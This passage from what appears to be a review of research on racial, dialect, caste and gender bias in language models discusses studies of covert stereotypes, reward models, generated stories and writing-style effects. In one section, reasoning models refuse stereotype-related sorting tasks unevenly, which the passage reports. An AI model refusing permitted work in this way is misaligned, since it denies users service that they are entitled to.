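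The stereotypes might arise because the crowd workers' translations are tidier than the tweets, or because a model responds negatively to any untidy or nonstandard writing. Hofmann and colleagues tested both explanations with noisy texts and with other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and found neither adequate. Individual features of African American English, such as "finna" for the immediate future or a missing "is," also triggered the stereotypes.

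Larger models predicted text in African American English better than smaller ones did, but they had stronger covert stereotypes. Poor comprehension therefore does not explain the stereotypes well, because they should have weakened as comprehension improved. Larger models may instead learn more of what people write online about the dialect's speakers, partly from the imitations and parodies that the audits found in training text.

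### What human feedback changed

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which it trained with human feedback. Favorability runs from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Favorability of overt stereotypes | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Favorability of covert stereotypes | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Strength of covert stereotypes | 0.153 | 0.187 |

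Only the first change was statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues write that human feedback "exacerbates" the discrepancy between overt and covert stereotypes. The discrepancy did grow, but this was because the overt stereotypes improved. They also write in their discussion that models trained with human feedback have stronger covert prejudice, but this comparison does not establish that.

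They suggest that developers know about open racism, so they filter and tune against it, while common preference data contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. This is plausible, but GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are commercial products that may differ in more than human feedback. A stronger test would measure one model's bias before and after preference tuning.

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, ran that test on the pretrained versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They applied three ordinary preference-tuning methods to Llama 3 and one of them to Mistral, using data that rank answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. Overt associations shifted, but the overall pattern of covert associations hardly changed under any method, so the covert bias was already present after pretraining.

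Barnhart and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, so more extensive tuning may have a larger effect. Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta tuned far more heavily, did show a different covert pattern, linking most traits, good and bad, more with Standard American English. The stereotypes also differed from those in Hofmann's result. The pretrained Llama 3 linked both very unfavorable and very favorable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with the standard variety.

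### Newer models

The broadest replication, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), tested 19 models from nine organizations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 models rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone (average gap −0.77) and their writers as less educated (−0.69) and less hireable (−0.31). Sixteen also rated the writers as less intelligent, but that gap was smaller (−0.18) and statistically significant in only 11 models.

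A company that uses a model's ratings of professional tone to choose staff repeats other employers' prejudice against a dialect, even if the ratings accurately predict how those employers react to it. Ratings of intelligence cannot be defended even as accurate predictions, because dialect is no evidence of intelligence.

The study attributes the gaps to prejudice in the training data because they appear in models from many organizations. That makes it unlikely that the gaps come from something peculiar to one company. But developers also use similar tokenizers, filters and preference tuning, which could produce similar gaps across their models.

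Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate Hofmann's 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. They reported the gaps between paired tweets as Cohen's $d$, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, where 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. When the models rated one tweet at a time, the gaps were mostly small to medium. They reached about 0.6 to 0.7 for how articulate the tweet was and stayed below 0.2 for determination.

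The gaps usually grew when the models saw both versions together. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by 52% on average, though the increase was less consistent in other versions of Llama. This matters for software that ranks candidates, although real candidates rarely submit two versions of one sentence.

Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect often increased the bias in side-by-side comparisons, which they present as contrary to Hofmann's result. But Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group without showing any dialect, while Kondapally and colleagues showed the tweet and named its dialect. Preference tuning may train a model to describe African Americans favorably without reducing its bias against dialects. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) is consistent with this explanation, since naming a dialect produced more bias than using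 it in 70% of the significant comparisons on word associations.

Models also combine polite wording with stereotypes when they write in the dialect themselves. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models' texts often contained stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing, phrased in extremely positive terms.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested which variety of English models are more likely to write. The study split each of 17,479 real tweets into an opening and a continuation. All six models assigned a higher probability to the Standard American English continuation, even when the opening was in African American English.

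Part of this preference may arise because people wrote the tweets but Google's Gemini wrote the standard versions, and language models tend to assign higher probability to machine-written text. The results were less uniform when the researchers asked the models to choose a continuation. After an opening in African American English, Phi-4 chose the standard continuation 59.9% of the time, but Gemma 3 chose the matching dialect 63.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 chose about evenly. A model that assigns low probability to a dialect therefore does not always avoid it when asked to choose a continuation.

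### Tokens and reasoning in "The Dialect Tax"

These experiments test finished models or a single stage of training. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, instead looked for a gap between dialects at each stage from tokenization to the final answer. The word "tax" compares this gap to an extra charge that speakers of some dialects pay for the same service.

Yang counted tokens in the paired tweets with seven tokenizers, including GPT-5's. The African American English versions needed an average of 0.07 more tokens per word, or about 70 more in a 1,000-word text. This slightly raises the cost where a company charges by the token.

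Yang also used a program that applies grammatical rules to turn standard sentences into five other varieties. Appalachian, African American and Chicano English needed more tokens than the standard version, but Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer. The Indian and Singaporean texts were still much harder for models to predict, so a low token count does not mean that a model handles a dialect well. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts each token on average, was 4.0 times that of the standard version for Indian English and 4.9 times for Singaporean English, compared with 3.1 times for African American English.

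Yang points out that the varieties with higher token counts are spoken by groups with below-average incomes in the United States, and those with lower counts by groups with above-average incomes. With only five varieties, this could easily be a coincidence. The income figure for Indian English also comes from Indian immigrants in the United States, who are a small share of its speakers worldwide.

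To compare reasoning, Yang used about 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning that speakers of African American English had rewritten in their dialect. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the eight models when they could write out their reasoning.

| Model | Standard American English | African American English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 |
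| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 |

All eight models scored lower overall on problems in African American English than on the standard version, with or without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 gave about a third more wrong answers in the dialect, although the gap between its scores was small. The gap did not appear in every kind of problem. Qwen 3 8B, for example, solved 74.7% of the planning problems in African American English and 68.9% in the standard version.

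Many of the problems come from public test sets, so the models may have seen the standard wording during training. Yang's results suggest that memorization doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy. In a separate comparison, African American English lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while random character errors and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2. Translation also removes the familiar English wording, so memorization alone should have made translated problems harder too.

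### Does the tokenizer cause the gap?

If the tokenizer splits dialect words awkwardly, the model might misread them. Yang tested this by giving nine models the problems one character at a time, which split both dialects the same way. The accuracy gap between the dialects grew in five models and shrank in four, which is about what chance would produce.

This is good evidence that the way a tokenizer splits a prompt does not cause most of the reasoning gap. The tokenizer could still have contributed during training, because the models learned from ordinary tokens and Yang changed the tokenization only for the test. Ruling that out would require training two models on the same text, one with ordinary tokens and one with characters.

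Yang also checked whether a simple classifier could identify the dialect of a problem from a model's internal activations just before the answer. The classifier was right at least 99% of the time when the text was split into ordinary tokens and at least 86% of the time when it was split into single characters. The activations therefore contain information about dialect in both cases. A model needs this information to reply in the same dialect, so its presence is not in itself a bias.

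### What the gradients measure

During pretraining, each document changes the model's parameters slightly. The *gradient* gives the direction and size of that change. Yang calculated, in nine pretrained models, gradients for the reasoning problems and compared their directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Compared with a problem in Standard American English | Average similarity |
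|---|---|
| A different problem in Standard American English | 0.57 |
| The same problem with 5% of characters swapped | 0.50 |
| The same problem with 15% of characters dropped | 0.36 |
| The same problem in African American English | 0.35 |
| The same problem with random capitals | 0.34 |

The gradients for the standard English and dialect versions of the same problem were less similar than the gradients for two different problems in standard English. Yang concludes that dialect versions are harder for models to learn from than unrelated standard text.

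The measurement does not support such a strong conclusion. A gradient reflects every word the model predicts, including grammar and spelling, and the two versions use different words. Even a fair model would have to learn different things from "he running" and "he is running." Even different problems in the standard dialect share spelling, grammar and much of the wording typical of test questions. Adding random capitals lowered the similarity about as much as the dialect did, which suggests that this test mostly measures how a text looks.

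The models' prediction errors are easier to interpret. All nine models predicted the African American English versions less well than the standard versions. The log-probability per token was 0.56 lower on average, which means that a token in the dialect version typically received only about 57% of the probability of a token in the standard version. Models that had seen very little of the dialect would be expected to show this gap. It measures unfamiliarity, which can lower the quality of service even without a hostile stereotype.

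### Two answers about reward models

Yang gave ten reward models the reasoning problems in both dialects, with the same correct answer for both versions of a problem. Eight had a statistically significant preference overall, but the direction depended on the task. On average, they gave higher scores when programming problems were in the standard dialect (by 0.43) and when planning problems were in African American English (by 0.14). The differences were small, at most 0.25 standard deviations.

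Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found a much more consistent bias. They tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American English. All 17 models picked the better answer less often after translation, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in Standard American English, one model correctly scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave the number. When the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the answer with the number higher. The models also scored answers in African American English 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations lower than the same answers in Standard American English.

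The findings differ mainly because Yang changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer fixed, while Mire and colleagues also changed the dialect of the answer. A reward model might not penalize questions in a dialect but still give lower scores to answers in it. Yang also used problems with one correct answer, rewritten by dialect speakers, while Mire and colleagues used automatically translated prompts about helpfulness and safety.

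In preference tuning, the dialect of the answer matters more than the dialect of the prompt. Tuning compares answers to the same prompt, so a bonus or penalty for the prompt's dialect cancels out, as the equations in the theory section show. The reversals that Yang found could therefore leave an assistant's replies unchanged. In another of Mire's tests, the prompt stayed in African American English and only the answer's dialect varied. All 17 models scored the Standard American English answer higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations, and tuning with such scores would push an assistant toward that dialect. Some speakers of African American English may want standard replies, so this push is harmful mainly when users can't choose the dialect.

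Yang also scored single words and word pieces as answers to the "greatest thing ever" question that Christian and colleagues used. Those found only in the dialect texts, such as "lil," scored higher on average than those found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate." But "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question in any dialect, so the result is weak evidence about attitudes to African American English.

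### When rules write the dialect

Many of these studies use software to produce their dialect texts, and critics object that the output is not real speech. A rule can delete "is" from a sentence, but it doesn't account for when a speaker would delete it, or which words and topics would go with it. People who checked the output of one set of rules used by Mire and colleagues rated its naturalness 3.01 out of 5.

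Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions. Six reward models scored the standard version significantly higher, nine scored the African American English version higher, and two showed no clear difference. The uniform penalty found with rule-made text did not appear in these pairs. Part of the change may come from the format, because the pairs were mostly tweets without prompts, which reward models rarely process. Still, the reward models may have penalized the rule-made text for clumsiness as well as dialect.

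The distortion can also go the other way. According to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, earlier research found that artificial dialect underestimates the effects of real dialect. Researchers therefore cannot correct for the distortion by assuming that rule-generated text always exaggerates the bias.

The objection is serious for Mire's accuracy and steering results and for the Indian and Singaporean English token counts, which all depend on rules. It does not affect the main findings about African American English. Hofmann's results on traits, jobs and verdicts came from real tweets, as did the figure of 0.07 extra tokens per word, and speakers of the dialect rewrote the reasoning problems. But tweets and rewritten test questions are narrow samples of how people write to an assistant.

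### A gap at every step, or a growing gap?

Yang concludes that the dialect tax is "encoded and accumulated" at every step of building a model. The measurements show some difference between dialects at each stage, though its direction varies among reward models. Accumulation is a stronger claim, because it means that the differences compound from one stage to the next.

These measurements cannot be added up or used to tell whether the gap is larger after one stage than before it, because tokens per word, gradient similarity, reward points and correct answers are different units. They also come from different models, since Yang used pretrained models for the gradients, assistants for the reasoning problems and separate reward models for the scores. Yang trained no models and acknowledges that the experiments cannot identify when the disparities arise.

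Yang changed only tokenization at the time of use, and the accuracy gap did not consistently shrink. If that step had added much to the disadvantage, removing its effect should have narrowed the gap. To test directly whether the disadvantage accumulates across training stages, researchers could give the same paired problems to every published checkpoint of one model, such as Olmo 3, and track the accuracy gap through pretraining, fine-tuning and preference tuning.

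There is better evidence for compounding in which tuning conceals a bias without removing it. Barnhart and colleagues measured the same models before and after preference tuning and found that overt associations changed more easily than covert ones. Hofmann's comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 suggests the same. A developer who checks only what a model says about African Americans when they are named could conclude that tuning had removed a prejudice that still affects how the model judges their writing.

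## Prompt experiments: stereotypes in stories, completions and answers

A stereotype is often visible only across many outputs, so researchers send a finished model hundreds or thousands of prompts and tally the responses. The dialect experiments did not state the speaker's group, but most prompt experiments either name a group or ask the model for a character and record the character's group.

### The main designs

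In *open-ended* experiments, researchers ask the model for a story or a description and count the traits, jobs or groups it supplies. In *matched pairs*, they compare its responses to two prompts that differ only in the group mentioned or implied. A *forced choice* limits the model to a few answers, such as "he," "she" and "they." This makes scoring easy, but *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) points out that fixed answers cannot capture the complexity of realistic conversations.

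An *association test* asks the model to sort words between two groups. For example, the model might receive the names Ben and Julia and a list of words about careers and families, and write one of the names beside each word. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual score, which for this example is

$$\text{score} = s_{\text{career}} + s_{\text{family}} - 1$$

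where $s_{\text{career}}$ is the share of career words that go to Ben and $s_{\text{family}}$ the share of family words that go to Julia. If Ben gets 90% of the career words and Julia 80% of the family words, the score is 0.7. A model that gave every word to Ben would score 0, so a simple preference for one name does not count as a stereotype.

Small changes in wording can alter the result of any of these designs. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) measured which pronouns six open models from 2023 and 2024 preferred for a person with, for example, a moustache or long hair. They then rephrased the prompts to mention gender or look more like test questions. On a scale from 0 (no change in pronoun probabilities) to 1 (complete change), most models averaged about 0.5. The more a prompt resembled a bias test, the more the models favored "they" over "he."

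Making a model choose one answer tended to show more bias than measuring the probabilities behind its choice. When Gao and Kreiss slightly changed prompts from earlier studies, the bias often shifted or reversed. A result from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence for or against bias.

### What 23 models put into their stories

StereoTales, which Le Jeune and colleagues published in May 2026 and the first section used to compare languages, is also the broadest open-ended experiment. It combined 79 character descriptions, such as "immigrant" or "senior," with 36 situations, such as playing chess or being in a car accident. Each model wrote one story of about 200 words for every combination in each language. This produced 2,844 stories per model and language, or about 65,000 in English across all 23 models.

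The prompt fixed one attribute of the main character and asked the model to reveal others, such as ethnicity, education and religion. Few users would ask for that, so the stories probably mention such attributes more often than ordinary fiction does. But the model still chose what education or religion to give the character.

Three smaller models then extracted the character's attributes from each story, using a fixed list of 19. Le Jeune and colleagues kept a value only if at least two of the models agreed on it. When they checked 30 English and French stories by hand, the extracted value contradicted theirs in 4.8% of cases. The rate was 13.3% for both immigration status and professional field, so findings about those attributes are less certain.

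To find associations, they compared how often a trait $b$ appears with a character type $a$ and how often it appears overall:

$$\text{lift}(a,b) = \frac{P(b \mid a)}{P(b)}$$

If 10% of all characters have only a basic education, but 30% of those from South or Central America do, the lift is 3. Le Jeune and colleagues kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. This threshold excludes some strong skews. For example, if half of a model's characters are women, the link from a job to "woman" reaches a lift of 2 only if every character with that job is a woman.

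This left 1,580 associations, many of them harmless, such as the link between old age and retirement. To find the harmful ones, Le Jeune and colleagues recruited 247 people in the United Kingdom. About eight people rated each association on a five-point scale for whether it reinforced a harmful stereotype. The 15% of associations with a median rating of at least 4 were counted as harmful.

Harmful associations per model ranged from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. All 23 models linked non-binary characters with the arts, 12 linked Jewish characters with finance, and three linked women with administrative jobs. These figures pool all ten languages, so they can't be taken as results for English alone. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two languages.

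In the English stories, Latin American immigrants were typically less educated, and asexual characters were disproportionately South Asian. Some harmful associations appeared in English and all nine other languages, including links between poverty and disability and between administrative work and women.

Christian characters had harmful associations in English too, which is surprising for a majority religion. Le Jeune and colleagues suspect that the models often portrayed these characters as working-class immigrants from Latin America. If so, the stereotype is about immigrants rather than Christians. The method compares only two attributes at a time, so it cannot test this explanation. The British raters, about 90% of them White, may also have missed some stereotypes more familiar to Americans.

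Larger and more capable models did no better. Le Jeune and colleagues found a weak tendency for models with higher scores on a public leaderboard to produce more harmful associations. Between a fifth and a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. Le Jeune and colleagues attribute this overlap to shared pretraining data and similar post-training methods, but the overlap doesn't show how much each contributes.

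The 23 models rated the same associations for harm, and their average ratings correlated fairly well with people's (0.64). But they rated stereotypes about education, income, religion and immigration as less harmful than people did, and stereotypes about gender as more harmful. Education and income were also among the attributes with the most harmful associations in the stories. The differences in ratings would make sense if developers had post-trained their models mainly to avoid sexism. A developer who used such a model to grade answers for preference tuning could train the next model to underrate the same harms.

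### Indian weddings, births and deaths

StereoTales compares groups with each other, so it cannot show whether a model's stories are more skewed than the real world. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) tested this for caste and religion in India in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* They had GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, write 7,200 stories in English about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. They read all the stories, recorded the characters' religion or caste, and compared each group's share with census data.

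Indian law recognizes three broad categories of disadvantaged groups. The Scheduled Castes include people once treated as "untouchable," the Scheduled Tribes are indigenous communities, and the Other Backward Classes are middle castes that remain marginalized. Everyone else belongs to the General castes, which are socially dominant.

Seth and colleagues asked the model to mention caste where relevant in half of the prompts. They also used three versions of the prompt, which encouraged variety to different degrees. The plain version asked for a story without showing the model its earlier ones. The other two included the earlier stories and asked for either "another" story or "a different" one. The table shows the results for Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state.

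| Group and event | Share of population | Plain request | "Another" story | "A different" story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General castes, births | 20% | 76% | 73% | 65% |
| General castes, weddings | 20% | 84% | 39% | 42% |
| General castes, deaths | 20% | 77% | 23% | 23% |
| Muslims, births | 19% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| Muslims, weddings | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Muslims, deaths | 19% | 1% | 5% | 0% |

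The four caste shares that Seth and colleagues give for the state add up to only 91%. Even if the remaining 9% all belonged to the General castes, the responses to the plain requests would still overrepresent those castes by a wide margin. This is the clearest example in the prompt experiments of amplification measured against the population.

Asking for variety had inconsistent effects. It nearly corrected the caste shares in stories about deaths in Uttar Pradesh but hardly changed those in stories about births, and Muslims remained almost absent. In Odisha, where 22% of people belong to Scheduled Tribes, asking for "a different" story about a death produced tribal characters 70% of the time. Many of these stories called a ritual "tribal" without naming a tribe, and 18.2% of the caste names in the Odisha stories were invented. A user who asks for more variety may get a vague or false description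 of the group that was missing.

The weddings had another flaw. If a model picked the castes of the bride and groom independently, the share of marriages between the three main caste categories would be

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of category $i$. For Uttar Pradesh this gives 59%, while the actual rate is about 9%. When Seth and colleagues asked for variety, the stories were much closer to 59%. GPT-4 Turbo seems to have swapped caste labels without representing the taboo that keeps most couples within their caste. The stories look tolerant, but they leave out a barrier that many Indian couples face.

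### Winner-takes-all

Seth and colleagues suggest that the model has a *winner-takes-all* tendency, in which a group that is modestly more common than others in the training text appears in nearly all the stories. As the theory section showed, preference tuning that favors typical text could cause this by raising the odds to a power greater than one.

In Uttar Pradesh, Hindus outnumber Muslims 80 to 19. Raising those odds to the power of about 3.2 gives 98 to 1, the ratio in the birth stories. That exponent is close to the 3.3 calculated from the illustrative values in the theory section.

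The same calculation fails for caste. The Other Backward Classes are half of the state's population, so sharpening should raise their share of the stories to about 90%, but they had only 19% of the birth stories. So either the caste shares in the training text differ from those in the population, or some later step favors the General castes in particular. The training text is an obvious candidate, because dominant castes have better access to the internet and probably write more of the text on it.

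Seth and colleagues acknowledge that they used population share only as an approximation of the training data, which OpenAI has not published. The birth stories contained four times as many characters from the General castes as from the Other Backward Classes. Without any sharpening, the relevant text would have to favor the General castes by the same four to one, but with a sharpening exponent of 3.2, a ratio of about 1.5 to one would be enough. It is therefore impossible to tell from the stories alone whether the text is very skewed, or only mildly skewed and the method exaggerates it.

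Seth and colleagues support the second explanation by arguing that Wikipedia and similar sources contain plenty of text about Indian Muslims, so a lack of text cannot explain why Muslims are almost absent from the stories. This argument is plausible but not conclusive, because English writers may specify "a Muslim wedding" but call a Hindu one just "a wedding in Uttar Pradesh." A prompt that doesn't name a religion would then match mostly text about Hindus, however much the corpus contained about Muslims.

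Seth and colleagues also blame the pursuit of likelihood itself, probably wrongly, because pretraining rewards a model for matching the proportions in its text, as the nurses example showed. Decoding is also an unlikely cause, because they used OpenAI's default settings, and the default temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If GPT-4 Turbo did exaggerate its training text, preference tuning is the more likely reason. Researchers could test this with an open model such as Olmo 3 by comparing how often weddings appear in its training text and in stories from each checkpoint.

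### Caste and jobs

Zaveri and Shah (2025), in *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4 (2023). They asked the models for 50 invented names for each of 128 groups of occupations. Scheduled Castes make up 17.9% of India's workers, but at most 4% of the surnames in any of the nine broad occupational divisions were classed as Scheduled Caste. The true gap is probably smaller, because Zaveri and Shah assigned each surname to the caste group in which it is most common. A surname whose bearers are 40% Scheduled Caste and 60% from another group would not count as Scheduled Caste at all.

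To correct the underrepresentation of disadvantaged castes, the researchers asked for names from all castes. The disadvantaged groups then appeared more often, but mainly in jobs that require little schooling.

In a further test, the models chose three of 12 engineering candidates, 1,000 times. The researchers attached surnames to the résumés at random, with four candidates from Scheduled Castes, four from Scheduled Tribes and four from other groups. Candidates from the two disadvantaged groups were two thirds of the applicants but only 16% of those the models chose. Random assignment rules out differences in qualifications as the cause. The models are old, but GPT-5's answers to sentences about caste, which a later section covers, suggest that the problem has not disappeared.

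### Extra work for reasoning models

Many recent models, called *reasoning models*, write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives researchers another way to look for associations. Psychologists measure people's associations by timing how fast they sort words. Most people are faster when men share a response key with careers than with families. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, adapted this test by counting the tokens in a model's reasoning instead of measuring time. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in November 2026, but the figures below come from the preprint.

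In one version, Lee and Lai instructed the model to categorize men as related to career and women as related to family, then asked where "Steve" belonged. In the other, they reversed the rule. They ran ten such tests, with 20 wordings of each question, on five models from 2025: o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B.

All the models except Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens in most tests when the rule went against the common association. For o3-mini, the average increase was 53%. In the tests about race and gender, Claude used more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype.

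Lee and Lai suggest that Claude's safety training caused the reversal. Claude often identified the test, and it discussed bias far more than the other models did. But it mentioned the test by name mostly when the rule contradicted the stereotype, the condition in which it used fewer tokens. Lee and Lai therefore do not settle on a mechanism.

The user sees only the answer, so the extra tokens are not in themselves a biased output. They may not indicate prejudice either, since all five models also used more tokens when the rule paired flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. The test seems to measure how unusual a pairing is, as one would expect with models trained to predict text.

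The refusals are more worrying, because a user would see them. Of the requests that o3-mini refused, 85% asked for a pairing that contradicted a stereotype, while 84% of those Claude refused asked for one that matched a stereotype. Nearly all refusals by any model came from the tests about race. If safety training caused the refusals, it had opposite effects on the two models.

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning reduces bias in models' final answers. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* reports that it does for some models or topics, as its title indicates. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* and found no significant reduction.

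### Same request, different style

The experiments so far concerned the social group of a person mentioned in the text. In *It's How You Ask*, Johns Hopkins researchers Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested whether models serve some users less well than others. Women tend to use more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), words such as "we" and "our," and expressive adjectives such as "lovely" than men do. The researchers took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each one twice, once adding these features and once removing them.

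They gave both versions to GPT-4 and Mistral 7B (both 2023) and to Gemma 2 27B and a small Llama 3 model (both 2024). For emails and job applications, requests in the woman-associated style generally led to replies with shorter words and a lower reading grade. Replies to these requests were also less formal for all three kinds of document. Differences in length were less consistent, and GPT-4's emails had a more varied vocabulary when the request was in the woman-associated style.

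Whether these replies are worse depends on the standard used to judge them. Many companies want their staff to write plain emails, and a readable email may do its job better. A fairer complaint is that two people who need the same document should get equally good ones whatever their writing style, and there is some evidence that they don't. Dunham (2026) reports in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* that researchers had an AI judge compare replies for authority and competence. The judge mostly chose the replies to man-associated requests, though people might choose differently.

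The model may simply have copied the style of the request. Van Koevering and Field reject this explanation because the complexity of a request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of replies. But that figure covers all variation, including differences between one job application and another, so copying could still explain more than a third of the gap between the two styles.

The task may also have changed slightly. In their example, one request tells the model to compose an email, and the other suggests composing it together. The reply to the second opens with a friendly offer of help. If the scores covered the whole reply, some of the informality came from this opening, which the user's colleagues would never see.

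Van Koevering and Field found that adding a man's or a woman's name for the signature had virtually no effect on the reply. This resembles the dialect results, where models treated a named group well but reacted to its way of writing. It also makes it less clear that the models inferred the user's gender at all. Inside a small Llama model, the researchers could detect the style almost perfectly (98.8%) but the gender of the name much less well (71.7%), and the two appeared largely independent. The models may respond to hedging the same way whoever hedges. Women would still be affected more often, but the cause would be a response to style rather than a stereotype about women.

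The effect in daily use is probably smaller than in the experiment, because real users rarely combine all these features. Only 5.1% of full-sentence requests in the collection contained a hedge, and 0.66% contained a tag question.

### Are these just trick questions?

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) use the term "trick tests" for artificial questions, such as whether "Steve" belongs with careers or families, and doubt that they predict bias in realistic use. They compared three trick tests with three realistic tasks, all about gender and occupations. In one trick test, a model must identify who "he" refers to in a sentence about a physician and a secretary. The realistic tasks were to write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary customers, and exercises for people learning English.

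Across seven assistants available by 2024, results on the two kinds of test did not correspond. A developer who chose the model with the least bias on a trick test would have been no more likely than chance to get the one that produced the least biased stories, profiles or exercises. But with only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

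By contrast, Jia and colleagues found that in their ten models, stronger associations between groups and stereotypes predicted more discriminatory choices in simulated medical decisions. Choosing between two patients is more like a word-sorting task than writing a bedtime story is, so association tests may predict some kinds of behavior and not others.

Artificial tests can hide bias, although critics sometimes cite their artificiality to suggest that researchers exaggerate it. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ, the multiple-choice test with the janitor and the scientist, yet recent Claude models produced harmful associations in StereoTales. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that instructions against bias worked almost perfectly in simple tests of simulated hiring, but adding a description of a real company, Meta, produced a racial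 bias of 6% to 9% in three leading models.

Another objection is that some group differences in text are accurate. Disabled people are poorer than average in many countries, so a model that links poverty with disability may be reflecting a fact. Whether it should reflect that fact depends on the norm, as with the fictional nurses. The objection doesn't apply when the output departs from reality, as in the stories without Muslims, or when researchers assign names at random.

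The designs differ in how well they withstand the two objections.

| Experiment | Newest model tested | Does it resemble ordinary use? | Could accuracy excuse the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoTales | 2026 | Partly, since the prompt asks for many personal details | For some associations |
| Stories about Indian life events | 2023 | Mostly | No, the stories are less accurate than the census |
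| Résumés with random surnames | 2023 | Mostly | No, qualifications do not depend on the surname |
| Reasoning tokens | 2025 | No | Partly, since unusual pairings may need more checking |
| Requests in two styles | 2024 | Mostly, though GPT-4 exaggerated the styles | No, both versions ask for the same document |

Lum and colleagues found that bias was largely uncorrelated across the bedtime stories, customer profiles and English exercises, so a model that does well on one realistic task may do badly on another. A publisher of children's stories would therefore learn more from testing a few hundred of the model's children's stories than from any general bias score.

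## Rewriting experiments: what changes when a model polishes English

Unlike a story that a model invents, a polished text has an original to compare it with, so researchers can directly measure what the model removed or added. They ask a model to improve real emails, stories or essays, then compare the two versions. Some count particular words, such as pronouns or regional expressions. Others train a classifier to predict something about the writer, such as their native language, and test whether it still can after the rewrite.

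### Correction, flattening and changed identity

Polishing always changes something, so a count of changes cannot by itself show harm. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines erasure as playing something down, compared with a better alternative that does less to repeat an undesirable social pattern. The definition also requires a standard for what the output should contain. For example, a summary cannot erase a person's nationality if the original article never mentioned it.

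Edits to a person's English can have three kinds of outcome. A *wanted correction* fixes what the writer would call a mistake, or moves the text to a standard the writer asked for. *Flattened style* keeps the facts but replaces the writer's manner with a more common one. *Changed identity* gives readers a different idea of who the writer is, for example when "my wife" becomes "my husband" or when ChatGPT changes a surname, a case covered in the next section. The same edit can fall into different categories depending on whom it is for. Changing "colour" to "color" is a wanted correction for a magazine in Chicago but flattens the style of one in Leeds.

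### Regional expressions

"Kindly do the needful and revert back", a common request in Indian office emails, means roughly "please do what is necessary and reply." *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) tested whether such expressions remain after a language model polishes the text. The study used 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles: 601 in Indian English, 261 in Singaporean English, 89 in Nigerian English and, for comparison, 539 in American English. Five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rewrote every text under three prompts, producing 22,350 rewrites.

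The baseline prompt asked for text that was "more professional & grammatically correct." A neutral prompt asked only for better clarity and grammar, and a preservation prompt added that the model should keep the writer's cultural voice and regional expressions. A program then searched each version for 108 expressions, or *markers*, typical of the three non-American varieties. If $M_{\text{original}}$ is the number of markers in the original and $M_{\text{output}}$ the number in the rewrite, then

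$$\text{erasure rate} = \frac{M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{output}}}{M_{\text{original}}}$$

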